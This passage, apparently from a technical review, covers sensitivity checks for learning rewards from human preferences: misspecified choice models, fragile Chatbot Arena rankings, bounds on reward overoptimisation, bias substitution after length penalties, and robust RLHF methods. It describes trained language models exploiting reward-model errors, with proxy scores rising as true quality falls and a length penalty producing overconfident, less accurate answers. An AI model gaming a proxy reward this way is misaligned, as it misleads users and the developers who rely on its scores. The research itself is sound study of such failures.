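A wrong belief about how the world works can do the same damage. A shortcut might gain the commuter 100 points when it is clear and lose 100 when it is jammed. On average, it is then worth nothing if it is clear half the time, and 2 points if it is clear 51 per cent of the time. With larger gains and losses, the same error of one percentage point could outweigh everything else the commuter cares about.

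An error in the noise level, by contrast, does no harm on this measure, because it only multiplies the whole reward by a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point and bounds the loss when the learner treats the demonstrator's behaviour as optimal at the wrong noise level. The bound grows with the square of the relative error, so it is 25 times as large for a 50 per cent error as for a 10 per cent one. The scale of the reward also matters when developers weigh the reward against a penalty, as they do when training language models.

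| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | A few parameters, with one best fit | Almost any reward |
| Distance between rewards | Squared difference in parameters | Difference in how they rank courses of action |
| What the guarantee covers | The average over possible data sets | Every possible reward |
| Small error in the discount rate | Small error if log-concavity holds | Possibly a very large error |
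| Wrong noise level | Can count as an error | Harmless |

The theorems don't contradict each other. Skalse and Abate's counterexamples for the discount rate need large rewards that almost cancel out. If none of these rewards could exceed 10 points, using a discount rate of 0.89 instead of 0.9 would change the value of the halfway stop by at most 0.1 points. Hong and colleagues exclude ambiguous rewards by assuming that only one reward fits best. Skalse and Abate object that this is rarely true, and that nobody knows how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which log-concavity fails.

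Their guarantee can also be too weak to use. For the discount rate, they bound the divergence by a multiple of the error in the rate. With five possible moves, rewards of up to 3 points, and rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound guarantees only that the divergence is below 500. A developer who already knows that the reward lies between 1 and 4, as in their grid worlds, would learn nothing from this. Their reassurance comes mainly from the experiments.

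An older example suggests that ordinary human biases can be just as damaging as contrived ones. In an essay on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and starts on the last possible day. After six days, an algorithm that models her as planning rationally, apart from random noise, assigns a high probability to her not caring about the paper. An algorithm that allows for procrastination never does. When Alice does the work, the first algorithm attributes the whole episode to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to where it began.

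Steinhardt and Evans also explain why a model that predicts behaviour accurately may still explain it wrongly. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but has a few small mistakes may predict fewer days correctly, so an algorithm that selects for accurate prediction could choose the wrong explanation.

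Skalse and Abate's pessimism is more reasonable when developers want to learn open-ended values from behaviour, because nothing then rules out the damaging rewards. Hong and colleagues' optimism is more reasonable for a narrow task with a few unknowns, but instead of relying on a theorem, a developer can check it by inferring the reward again under several plausible discount rates and beliefs, and reporting whether any important decisions change.

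### Options that people never considered

A model of choice must also specify which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

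Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four grid worlds, where a robot observed a person's route past patches of lava and inferred how much the person minded the lava and the time taken. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that had correct information about the person's options.

| The robot's mistake | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Overlooks some options, but not the best one | 0.04 |
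| Imagines extra options, none better than the person's best | −0.04 |
| Imagines extra options, including a better one | 0.23 |
| Imagines a better option and also overlooks some real ones | 2.06 |

The first two losses cancel exactly, because the cases mirror each other. If the person would make the same choice from either set of options, swapping the real set with the imagined one turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. In the last case, the largest loss was 24.7. There the person's choice can be the worst of the options the robot has in mind, and the robot then learns the opposite of what the person wants. But the median loss was zero for every kind of mistake.

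These mistakes can be ordinary. In a fifth grid world, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people naturally might. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. It concluded that the person did not much mind lava, when the person had not thought of that route.

Raters may not know all the options available to them. Paired comparisons largely avoid this problem because the rater sees both answers, but it can arise when developers infer preferences from usage logs. For example, a user who accepts a flattering first draft may not know that the assistant has a setting for franker feedback.

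## Checking whether a few judgements or analysis choices decide the result

Most sensitivity analyses change an assumption and recalculate the result. An auditor can also keep the assumptions and make a small change to the data or the analysis, such as removing a few votes or treating ties differently. If the conclusion then reverses, it is less secure than one would expect from the size of the data set.

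### Removing the most influential data

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) looks for the smallest group of data points whose removal would overturn a conclusion. Trying every group would take too long. A data set of 400 points contains over a billion groups of four, which would take more than 33 years to check at one second each.

The method gives each data point a weight, from 1 if the point counts fully to 0 if the analyst removes it. It calculates how fast the result changes as each weight starts to fall, and adds up the largest effects until their total should be enough to overturn the conclusion. The analyst then repeats the analysis without those points.

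In the candour example, 480 of 800 raters chose the candid answer. Removing one of those votes lowers the 60 per cent share by about 0.05 points, so the method predicts that removing 200 would lower it to 50 per cent. A recount without those 200 votes leaves 280 out of 600, or 47 per cent. Removing 161 is enough to end the majority, fewer than predicted because each remaining vote counts for more as the total shrinks. The approximation works best when the fraction removed is small. Reversing the result takes about a fifth of the votes, so candour's lead does not depend on a handful of raters.

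Some published findings change when a very small share of the data is removed. In a Mexican trial of small business loans, with about 16,500 households, access to credit appeared to lower profits by $4.55 a fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40, and removing 15 produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03. The original estimate was uncertain, but more precise results can also be fragile. In Oregon, a lottery gave adults on low incomes the chance to enrol in Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Winners were 2.9 percentage points more likely to say that their health was not poor, a result nearly six standard errors from zero. Removing 156 of about 23,000 people reversed that result. Other results that Broderick and colleagues examined held even after 5 or 10 per cent of the data was removed.

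### Why a standard error does not reveal this

Suppose 50.5 per cent of 10,000 raters prefer candour. The standard error is 0.5 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. With a million raters and the same split, the standard error is 0.05 points and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. But in both cases, removing 1 per cent of the votes produces a tie if all the removed votes were for candour.

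The two measures share an ingredient, which Broderick and colleagues call noise and which reflects how much the influence of individual data points varies:

standard error = noise / √(number of data points)

largest change from removing data ≈ noise × shape

The shape depends mainly on the fraction removed. If that fraction is 1 per cent and the influences follow a normal distribution, the shape is about 0.027, however many data points there are. With more than about 5,400 data points, removing 1 per cent of them can therefore reverse a result that only just reaches significance, even if the model is exactly right and the data contain no outliers.

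Removing the worst possible 1 per cent of a sample is hypothetical, but real samples do lose people in ways that aren't random, and the people affected by a decision always differ somewhat from those in the study. Broderick and colleagues recommend treating a fragile result as less likely to hold in a slightly different population, rather than discarding it.

When the check finds that a result is fragile, the analyst can be certain of it, having removed the data and seen the conclusion change. A pass is less conclusive, because the approximation may have missed a group of data points whose removal would change the conclusion. For example, when two extreme points lie close together, removing either one may barely move a regression line, so neither looks influential, but removing both can move it a long way.

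### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, applied the check to rankings of language models, using data that included a set of Chatbot Arena votes from the GPT-4 era. Their paper is probably the clearest example of applying an econometric sensitivity check to preference data.

Their method fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes, then compares the leader with each rival, starting with the closest. It calculates how much each vote contributes to the gap between the two, removes the votes that contribute most, up to a limit set in advance, and refits the scores. If the rival now leads, the search stops and lists the removed votes. To test the top five, the method compares each of them with the systems ranked below fifth. Checking both the leader and the top five on about 50,000 votes took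 less than three minutes on a personal computer.

| Data set | Who judged | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
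| Search Arena (answers using web search) | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to a much weaker model. One user had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for ideas for programming projects to put on a CV. Removing these two votes moves GPT-4-0125-preview above GPT-4-1106-preview. (The paper is inconsistent about which version originally ranked higher, but removing a model's losses should raise its score.) When Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, it rated GPT-4-0125-preview's answer clearly better in both cases.

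It makes sense that the check found upsets, because in a Bradley-Terry fit a vote affects a system's score roughly in proportion to how unexpected it was. A defeat that the model gave a 5 per cent chance has nearly twice the effect of a defeat by an equal opponent. A few careless votes in very uneven contests can therefore change the scores more than the same number in close ones.

Rankings based on human votes were more fragile in some tests, and rankings based on automated votes were more fragile in others. On Chatbot Arena, it took fewer human votes to change the top one, five or twenty, but fewer automated votes to change the top three. A single vote was enough to change the top ten in either ranking. On MT-bench, the rankings based on automated votes were more fragile in every test.

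Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because its 80 questions were designed to separate strong systems from weak ones and its raters are experts, most of them graduate students. Visitors to Chatbot Arena can ask anything, including for poems and film recommendations, where the choice between two good answers may be a matter of taste. MT-bench also compares only six systems, so its top systems may simply be further apart. Huang and colleagues recommend asking raters how confident they are, filtering out uninformative prompts and sending specialised ones to suitable raters.

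### Is a near-tie a problem?

If two systems are almost equally good, a few votes will decide which comes first. Huang and colleagues attribute much of the fragility to narrow gaps, and they found the same fragility in basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top NBA team. In the Chatbot Arena data, changing the leader took two votes, but it took 38 when they excluded the second-placed system and 63 when they excluded the second- to fifth-placed systems.

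That is still only 0.1 per cent of the votes, but the percentage makes the ranking look more fragile than it is. It is a share of all the votes, most of which may concern other systems, while every vote removed on Chatbot Arena involved at least one of the two systems that changed places. If the leader had taken part in 3,000 votes, 63 votes would be about 2 per cent of them.

The objection is largely right about the two votes. They show that the order of the top two systems meant very little, which matters to a company choosing between them. Broderick, quoted in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, says that if a system's lead depends on two or three votes, we can't assume it will consistently outperform the others in use.

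A confidence interval would also reveal a near-tie. Chatbot Arena's operators publish a second ranking, in which one system places below another only if their intervals do not overlap. Removing 29 votes was enough to add a system to the group tied for first in this ranking. A similar objection applies here, because some systems will be close to any cut-off. Removing votes at random had much less effect. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1 per cent of the Chatbot Arena votes, the leader stayed first in 77 out of 100 trials. In every other data set, the leader stayed first in all 100.

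The ordinary interval assumes that votes are independent draws from the population of interest, which is doubtful when one visitor can vote many times. The data-dropping check does not need this assumption. Its most practical use may be to identify the influential votes so that the company can read them. If most came from one visitor or one type of prompt, the company would know what to investigate.

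It would also help to test whether a few votes have more influence than we would expect by chance. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025, *Testing Most Influential Sets*) developed such a test for linear regression. They divide the data into blocks, find the most influential group in each, and use the results to estimate how large the maximum influence would normally be. A version for Bradley-Terry scores could distinguish an ordinary near-tie from a ranking that depends on a few abnormal votes.

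### The sensitivity matrix

Removing votes tests the data that a company has. To find out what happens if all the votes are slightly biased, it can use the sensitivity matrix of Andrews and colleagues. They consider estimates that an analyst obtains by making a model match several statistics in the data. The matrix has a row for each estimate and a column for each statistic, and each entry is the change in the estimate when that statistic changes by one unit. A reader who suspects an assumption works out how far its failure would shift each statistic, then calculates

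approximate bias in the estimate = sum of (matrix entry × shift in that statistic)

As an illustration, suppose a company compares candid, flattering and evasive answers in pairs and chooses the scores that come closest to the three observed log-odds, measured by squared error. The matrix is then:

| Estimated lead | Candid v. flattering | Flattering v. evasive | Candid v. evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
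| Candid over flattering | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Candid over evasive | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A critic points out that the evasive answers are short and that raters like length. If this adds 0.3 to the log-odds of candid against evasive, the candid answer's estimated lead over the flattering one is 0.1 too high, even though length had no effect on that comparison. If length also adds 0.3 to the log-odds of flattering against evasive, the two errors cancel. Each error is exactly a third of the length effect that causes it, however large that effect is, whereas most slopes of this kind are exact only for small violations.

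The matrix does not cover numbers that the analyst fixes in advance, such as the discount rate in inverse reinforcement learning. *Sensitivity to Calibrated Parameters* (2020) proposes a related measure for those.

For a reward model, the developer would first have to choose a few results to track, because the individual parameters of a neural network are of little interest in themselves. One result might be the average score gap between candid and flattering versions of 500 test answers. The developer would also have to express the suspected error as a specific change in the data, such as raters adding 0.3 to the log-odds of choosing the longer answer. The difficult step is calculating how that change would affect the results after training. The standard formula requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. It also assumes that training has fully converged, which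 may not be true of a large network.

The developer could freeze the language model and train only its final layer. The reward model would then be a logistic regression with perhaps a few thousand parameters, which would make both the sensitivity matrix and the data-dropping check practical. Otherwise the developer can change the labels, retrain the model and measure the difference, preferably several times, because two training runs on the same data can also differ.

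*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) comes close to this kind of check. It flipped some labels to favour long or sycophantic answers, then estimated how much individual labels influenced a reward model built from Llama-3-8B. The influence scores detected the flipped labels better than the other methods it tried, though influence had to be measured against a set of unbiased comparisons. The paper aimed to find bad labels and did not test whether a conclusion would hold without them.

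### Running every defensible analysis

Analysts also make choices that could reasonably have gone another way, such as which raters to exclude. In 2016 Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed running the analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce, which they called a multiverse analysis. A specification curve also varies the statistical choices. The analyst lists the reasonable combinations of choices, runs the analysis with each, plots the estimates in order of size, and shows underneath which choices produced each one (*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, 2026). Leamer's earlier extreme bounds analysis looks only for the smallest and largest estimates (*IPMAN*, 2026).

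The curve can show that the data do not settle a question. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with different personas analysed one survey data set on immigration and support for welfare. They produced 4,392 analyses that passed a review of their methods, with both positive and negative estimated effects. No single analysis choice separated the positive estimates from the negative ones.

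*The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (Crainic, Yee and Koh, 2026) applied the method to prompts. Researchers who use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents have to choose the model, the persona, the wording of the question, the style of the instructions, the randomness of the output and the number of examples. These choices gave 2,592 combinations across six models, and the study analysed 600 specifications on three questions from a 2024 American election survey. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans had a consistent direction in 95, 95 and 83 per cent of cases. On gun control, the wording of the question explained 16 per cent of the variation in answers and the choice of model 6.5 per cent. On the other two questions, the model mattered most.

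A developer could apply the same method to preference data. Filtering rules are easy to vary because the developer can rerun the analysis on votes it already has, and tie handling is almost as easy. If a system has 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, its win rate is 60 per cent when each tie counts as half a win and 62.5 per cent when ties are dropped. These percentages measure slightly different things, so the curve should show a result that can be compared under both rules, such as which system ranks first.

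To vary the instructions to raters, the company has to collect new votes, and it should assign the versions at random. It also has to check that all versions elicit the same judgement. "Choose the more helpful answer" and "choose the answer you prefer" elicit different judgements, so the company should plot their results as separate curves.

An analyst can raise the proportion of analyses that agree by adding near-duplicates of a favourable one, so this proportion is not the probability that the conclusion is true. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) cautions that there is no single correct set of alternatives, and that including many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect.

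Analyses can also agree because they share a false assumption. In the prompt study, the simulated partisan gaps on the well-posed questions were 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as those in the real survey. The agreement on direction did not reveal this exaggeration, which was found only by comparison with real respondents.

The same thing could happen in the candour example. Suppose 100 of the 800 raters answered within five seconds, and 70 of them chose the candid answer. Suppose also that 60 of the 800 failed an attention check, of whom 30 chose the candid answer, and that 20 raters did both, of whom 14 chose it.

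| Raters excluded | Share preferring candour |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Fast answers | 58.6% |
| Failed attention check | 60.8% |
| Both groups | 59.7% |

All four results lie within about two points of each other, but they all assume that the 200 raters who skipped are like those who answered. Without that assumption, the range was 48 to 68 per cent. Trying more filtering rules would produce more results that agree, but wouldn't test the assumption. The company should include at least one analysis that drops it, for example by counting every rater who skipped as preferring flattery.

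## Following an error in the reward into the trained system

A reward model can rank almost every test answer correctly and still train a system badly. Developers measure its errors on existing answers, but training moves the system towards whichever answers score highest, whether they are good or only overrated.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. As training continued, the reward model's scores kept rising, but scores from a stronger model, which stood in for real preferences, rose at first and then fell.

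### How far a small error can grow

The simplest kind of optimisation needs no training. In best-of-n sampling, the system writes n answers to a prompt and the user sees the one that the reward model scores highest. An answer can win only if it appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance of appearing in one. Selection therefore makes no answer more than n times as likely as before, and

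average error after selection ≤ n × average error before selection

If the average absolute error is 0.02 and n is 16, the error after selection is at most 0.32. If the reward model scores 98 per cent of answers correctly and overrates the rest by a full point, the chance that at least one of 16 samples is overrated is 28 per cent. If an overrated answer always wins, selection then raises the average error from 0.02 to 0.28, which is close to the limit. If the model were instead off by 0.02 on every answer, selection would leave the average error unchanged.

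Causal sensitivity analysis uses similar limits. The marginal sensitivity model, for example, limits how much unseen cases can differ from observed ones, and the analyst has to guess that limit. In best-of-n sampling, the developer sets the limit but doesn't know which answers the reward model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues prove a general version, in which the worst possible loss is the average error multiplied by the largest factor by which the system increases any answer's frequency relative to the reference data.

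Reinforcement learning can make that factor very large. In the ideal result described at the start, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score ÷ weight) and rescales. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the weight is 0.25, an answer can become up to about 55 times as likely, so an average error of 0.02 gives a bound of 1.09. Errors on this scale cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. With a weight of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

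Developers often track the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained system and the starting model. A standard inequality turns it into another bound, which holds for any positive number λ:

average error after training ≤ (KL divergence + log of the average of exp(λ × error) before training) / λ

If the average error before training is 0.02 and no error exceeds 1, the best choice of λ gives these limits:

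| KL divergence | Largest possible average error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3.9 or more | 1 |

This bound is looser than the first one. Best-of-16 sampling has a KL divergence of at most 1.84, for which the inequality limits the error to 0.63 instead of 0.32. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the training methods produced their best systems at divergences between 27 and 45. At a divergence of 27, the bound rules something out only if the reward model is completely wrong about at most one answer in 500 billion.

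The developer has to look at what the trained system produces, because an empty bound doesn't show that the system is bad and a low average error on the test answers doesn't show that it is good.

### Corrections that only seem to work

A developer who finds that a reward model favours long answers usually corrects the model and tests it again. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that such a test cannot show whether the correction worked.

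They test the reward model on prompts and answers that they call the audit distribution. A feature such as length is spurious if it gives no further information about the true reward once the prompt and the other features are known. To measure how much a reward model relies on each feature, they fit a linear formula to its scores on the audit distribution and read off the coefficients. A "single-axis mitigation" is any change that brings one of these coefficients closer to zero. The standard version subtracts the feature, multiplied by its coefficient, from every score. A second audit will then always find a coefficient of zero for that feature and unchanged coefficients for the others.

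The real outcome depends on how a system trained with the corrected reward model differs from one trained with the original:

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | At least one other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The proof uses three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, but the reward model adds up all three. They are uncorrelated in the audit data, and the correction removes length. The developer then trains one of four starting models, which differ only in how length goes together with the other two features in their answers. With a penalty weight of 1, the results are:

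| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length from training improves a model if its longer answers tend to be worse and harms it if they tend to be better. The reward model and the audit data are the same in all four cases, so every benchmark based on them gives the same result, even one that uses the true reward of each audited answer.

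The definition of "substitution" counts any change in another spurious feature, although the word suggests that one bias has replaced another. In two of the four cases, confidence falls, which a developer might welcome. This doesn't weaken the theorem, because reversing the sign of the first correlation would make confidence rise.

The theorem requires that the audit data differ from the starting model's own output. If the audited answers come from the starting model, a developer who knows the penalty weight can reweight the answers to match their probabilities after training and estimate the outcome. Lamparth and colleagues warn that this is unreliable when the trained system mostly gives answers that the starting model rarely produces. With a factor of 22,000, a handful of answers could determine the estimate.

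They also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with and without a penalty for length. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With the heaviest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. The chance that its stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one fell from 72 to 65 per cent. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the damage.

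Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they were before training, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. It is less clear that training began to favour confidence in place of length. A system trained to be brief may drop its caveats, and would then sound more confident whether or not the reward model scores confidence highly.

Published corrections have similar problems. Lamparth and colleagues tested one on five reward models that smooths out the relationship between score and length. When all the prompts in one benchmark were pooled, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. None of the 30 studies in a survey of bias corrections reported enough evidence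 to show that its correction had succeeded. Twelve showed that the trained system had improved, but did not measure whether other biases had changed.

### What the audit has to sample

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by sampling answers from two systems, one optimised for the original reward model and one for the corrected version. The developer needs to measure true quality and every spurious feature of concern in both sets of answers. They recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing at least two starting models from different families. Best-of-n sampling can replace full training. For example, a company that has corrected its reward model for length could use each version of the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers to each of 500 requests, then have raters compare the chosen answers for candour and accuracy.

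The developer should also report the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but doubles the gaps between scores, which changes what the system learns. In the earlier example, the system gave the flattering answer 3 per cent of the time. Doubling the scores would reduce this to 0.1 per cent.

This procedure still needs a measure of true quality, which the reward model was meant to provide, so it depends on careful human judgements of a small sample. It can also miss a bias that nobody thought to measure.

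### Testing reward models on altered text

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) test whether a reward model's judgements survive changes to the text that should not affect them. For each pair of answers, they calculate the Bradley-Terry probability that the model assigns to the better answer before and after altering the text. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.74, the difference is 0.06. The effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

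If the alteration had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs at random many times and counts how often this produces a drop at least as large as the real one. If that happens in 9 out of 999 random flips of the data, the p-value is (9 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.01. A reward model fails if the drop is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a margin set in advance. When there are many tests, a further procedure limits the share of false alarms.

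Zang and colleagues applied ten alterations to conversations from a public benchmark. Five changed the prompt, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant link, and five changed the answers, for example by adding headings or substituting synonyms. They report that 21 of 26 reward models failed. In their table, 22 have at least one significant drop, and 15 have drops for both altered prompts and altered answers. Translation caused a significant drop in 22 models, and synonyms did so in 20. The models were much more stable on mathematics and code than on conversation and safety.

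To test whether these weaknesses matter after training, the study took five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones. It used each to train two systems, one on clean data and one on altered data, and had GPT-4o compare the pair. The higher the reward model's risk score, the worse the altered-data system did against its clean-data counterpart (a rank correlation of −0.88). Choosing models from the extremes makes the correlation look stronger than it would be among typical models.

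The test is useful for finding faults, but passing it is weaker evidence that a reward model is stable. A small test set may fail to detect a real drop, so the four models that showed no significant drop may still be unstable. The altered texts are also an audit distribution in Lamparth and colleagues' sense, because they come from the developer's choices rather than from training. A developer could apply the same alterations to answers from the trained system, which would at least test the reward model on the kind of output it now has to score.

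### Training that tolerates one wrong model

Some methods are designed to make training less sensitive to errors. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adapts doubly robust estimation from causal inference. Researchers estimating a drug's effect can model how patients respond or model who receives the drug. A doubly robust estimate combines the two models and is right in large samples if either model is right.

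For language models, the target is the new system's win rate against the starting model. One way to estimate it is with a preference model that predicts raters' choices. Another is to reweight the recorded votes by how much more or less likely the new system is to give each answer, which requires knowing the starting model's probabilities. The doubly robust version starts with the prediction and uses the reweighted votes to correct its mistakes:

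estimate = predicted win rate + average of (weight × (actual vote − predicted vote))

where the weight is half the difference between the two answers' probability ratios.

Suppose the starting model gives candid and flattering answers equally often, and the new system gives candid ones 90 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of raters prefer candour and two answers of the same kind tie on average, the new system's true win rate is 54 per cent. A preference model that scores both kinds equally predicts 50 per cent. The recorded votes show that it underrates candour, and the correction adds the missing 4 points. If the preference model is right, its errors average zero, so wrong weights in the correction don't bias the estimate. But if it scores both kinds equally and the developer also wrongly believes that the starting model was candid 75 per cent of the time, the correction adds only 2 points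 and the estimate is 52 per cent.

Training then maximises the estimated win rate minus a KL penalty. In Xu and colleagues' error bound, the errors of the two models multiply, so two modest errors produce a small one. The corresponding bound for ordinary reinforcement learning grows in proportion to the reward model's error, and the bound for direct preference optimisation grows in proportion to the error in the starting model's probabilities.

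One test of the estimate used computer-generated film reviews, where the true win rate was 68.1 per cent. One condition replaced the preference model with random numbers, and another used the wrong starting model. With either fault alone, the error became small as the sample grew. With both, the error hardly shrank beyond 800 comparisons. In a summarisation task judged by GPT-4o, the new method beat seven variants of direct preference optimisation, with win rates from 57.5 to 98.5 per cent. In a dialogue task, the version that used a Bradley-Terry model beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, 57 per cent of the time but only matched direct preference optimisation. The version with a more flexible preference model did better.

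The method still works only if one of the two models is right, or both are nearly right. It also requires a fixed limit on the ratio of an answer's probability under the new system to its probability before. In practice, Xu and colleagues cap very large ratios to keep training stable, which weakens the correction where the new system has changed most. The method takes the votes as given, so it cannot correct for raters who skip or choose carelessly.

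### Training for the smallest regret

Wang and colleagues assume instead that the reward model is wrong by a limited amount. For each prompt, the true scores can differ from the reward model's by a total of at most δ, the radius. The developer can spread this total over the answers in any way. Ordinary robust training maximises the lowest reward the system could receive within this limit. Wang and colleagues minimise the system's largest regret, its shortfall from the best system for the same true scores. Manski's minimax-regret criterion works the same way.

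Suppose the candid, flattering and evasive answers score 1, 0.6 and 0. The candid answer's lead of 0.4 is close to the 0.41 that a 60–40 split implies. From the formulas of Wang and colleagues, the best mixtures of the three answers are:

| Radius δ | Smallest regret: candid / flattering / evasive | Highest worst-case reward: candid / flattering / evasive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 / 0 / 0% | 100 / 0 / 0% |
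| 0.5 | 90 / 10 / 0% | 50 / 50 / 0% |
| 1 | 70 / 30 / 0% | 50 / 50 / 0% |
| 2 | 57 / 37 / 7% | 33 / 33 / 33% |

Both methods choose only the candid answer until the radius reaches 0.4, the smallest error that could make flattery equally good. Above that radius, the worst-case method's choice does not depend on how far ahead the candid answer is, while the regret method still favours that answer.

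A language model has too many possible answers for an exact solution, so the practical algorithm adds a bonus to the scores of sampled answers. The bonus is based on which answers it would be worst to neglect if the reward model had underrated them. The radius grows with the KL divergence, because the reward model is probably less accurate on answers unlike the starting model's.

Wang and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters, using a reward model that agreed with a separate evaluation model on 85.7 per cent of pairs. The table shows each method's best result, as scored by the evaluation model, and the improvement measured by the reward model at the same point.

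| Method | Improvement on the evaluation model | Improvement on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Regret method | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Average of five reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case method | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The worst-case method did worse than ordinary training, so too much caution can do more harm than the error it protects against. The regret method's lead is encouraging but modest. Wang and colleagues tuned its settings with the evaluation model, which may explain part of the lead. The evaluation model is also only a stand-in for people. When the reward model matched the evaluation model on 95.2 per cent of pairs, the methods performed about equally well.

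The guarantee holds only if the true scores lie within the radius. The exact solution also assumes that the system's answers to each prompt can be set separately, but in a real model, training on one prompt affects the answers to others.

### Robust training or a tipping point

A company could instead leave training unchanged and report the tipping point, which is 0.4 points in the example. Anyone who thinks the reward model might overrate candour by more than that can reject the claim. Robust training builds one person's judgement about the error into the system, where other people can't easily see it.

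If the reward model was right, the regret method also lowers the average score from 1 to 0.88 at a radius of 1, because it gives the flattering answer 30 per cent of the time. The mixture limits the average regret over many conversations, but each user gets only one answer, and some get flattery that is worse according to the company's best evidence. For a single important choice such as this one, reporting the tipping point and collecting more evidence is better. Robust training makes more sense across millions of prompts that nobody will check individually. Doubly robust training needs no radius, so it is easier to justify than robust training when the developer knows the starting model's probabilities.

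The radius should be based on measured errors. Wang and colleagues suggest scoring some of the starting model's answers with both the reward model and a stronger evaluator, then using the total difference as a first guess. However, their experiments used a fixed radius of 40 for a group of 16 answers, or 2.5 points per answer, which is about as much as the reward model's scores rose during training. A radius that large works as a setting to tune, but it is hard to defend as an estimate of the error.

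The starting model's answers are also a poor guide to the errors that training will exploit. It would be better to optimise briefly against the reward model, have people judge a sample of the resulting answers, and set the radius from the errors they find. The company could compare the radius with known biases. The reward model discussed earlier added 0.81 points for eloquence, and with a radius of 0.81, the regret method would give the flattering answer about 25 per cent of the time.

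As with other sensitivity ranges, the company should choose the radius before the final evaluation, and should use different human judgements for the choice and the evaluation. It should also train systems at two or three other radii, including zero, and report whether its claim holds for each one.

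## Using test results to support a claim about deployment

Suppose the company wants to claim that its trained assistant rarely tells a user that a dangerous plan is safe. The company runs 3,000 test conversations, and the graders find no such failure. But an assistant that failed once in 5,000 conversations would pass all 3,000 tests more often than not. The company therefore has to work out how high the failure rate could be in the tests, and then how much higher it could be in deployment.

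### The rule of three

If the tests are independent and each has the same chance *p* of failing, the probability that *n* tests are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent confidence limit is the value of *p* that brings this probability down to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

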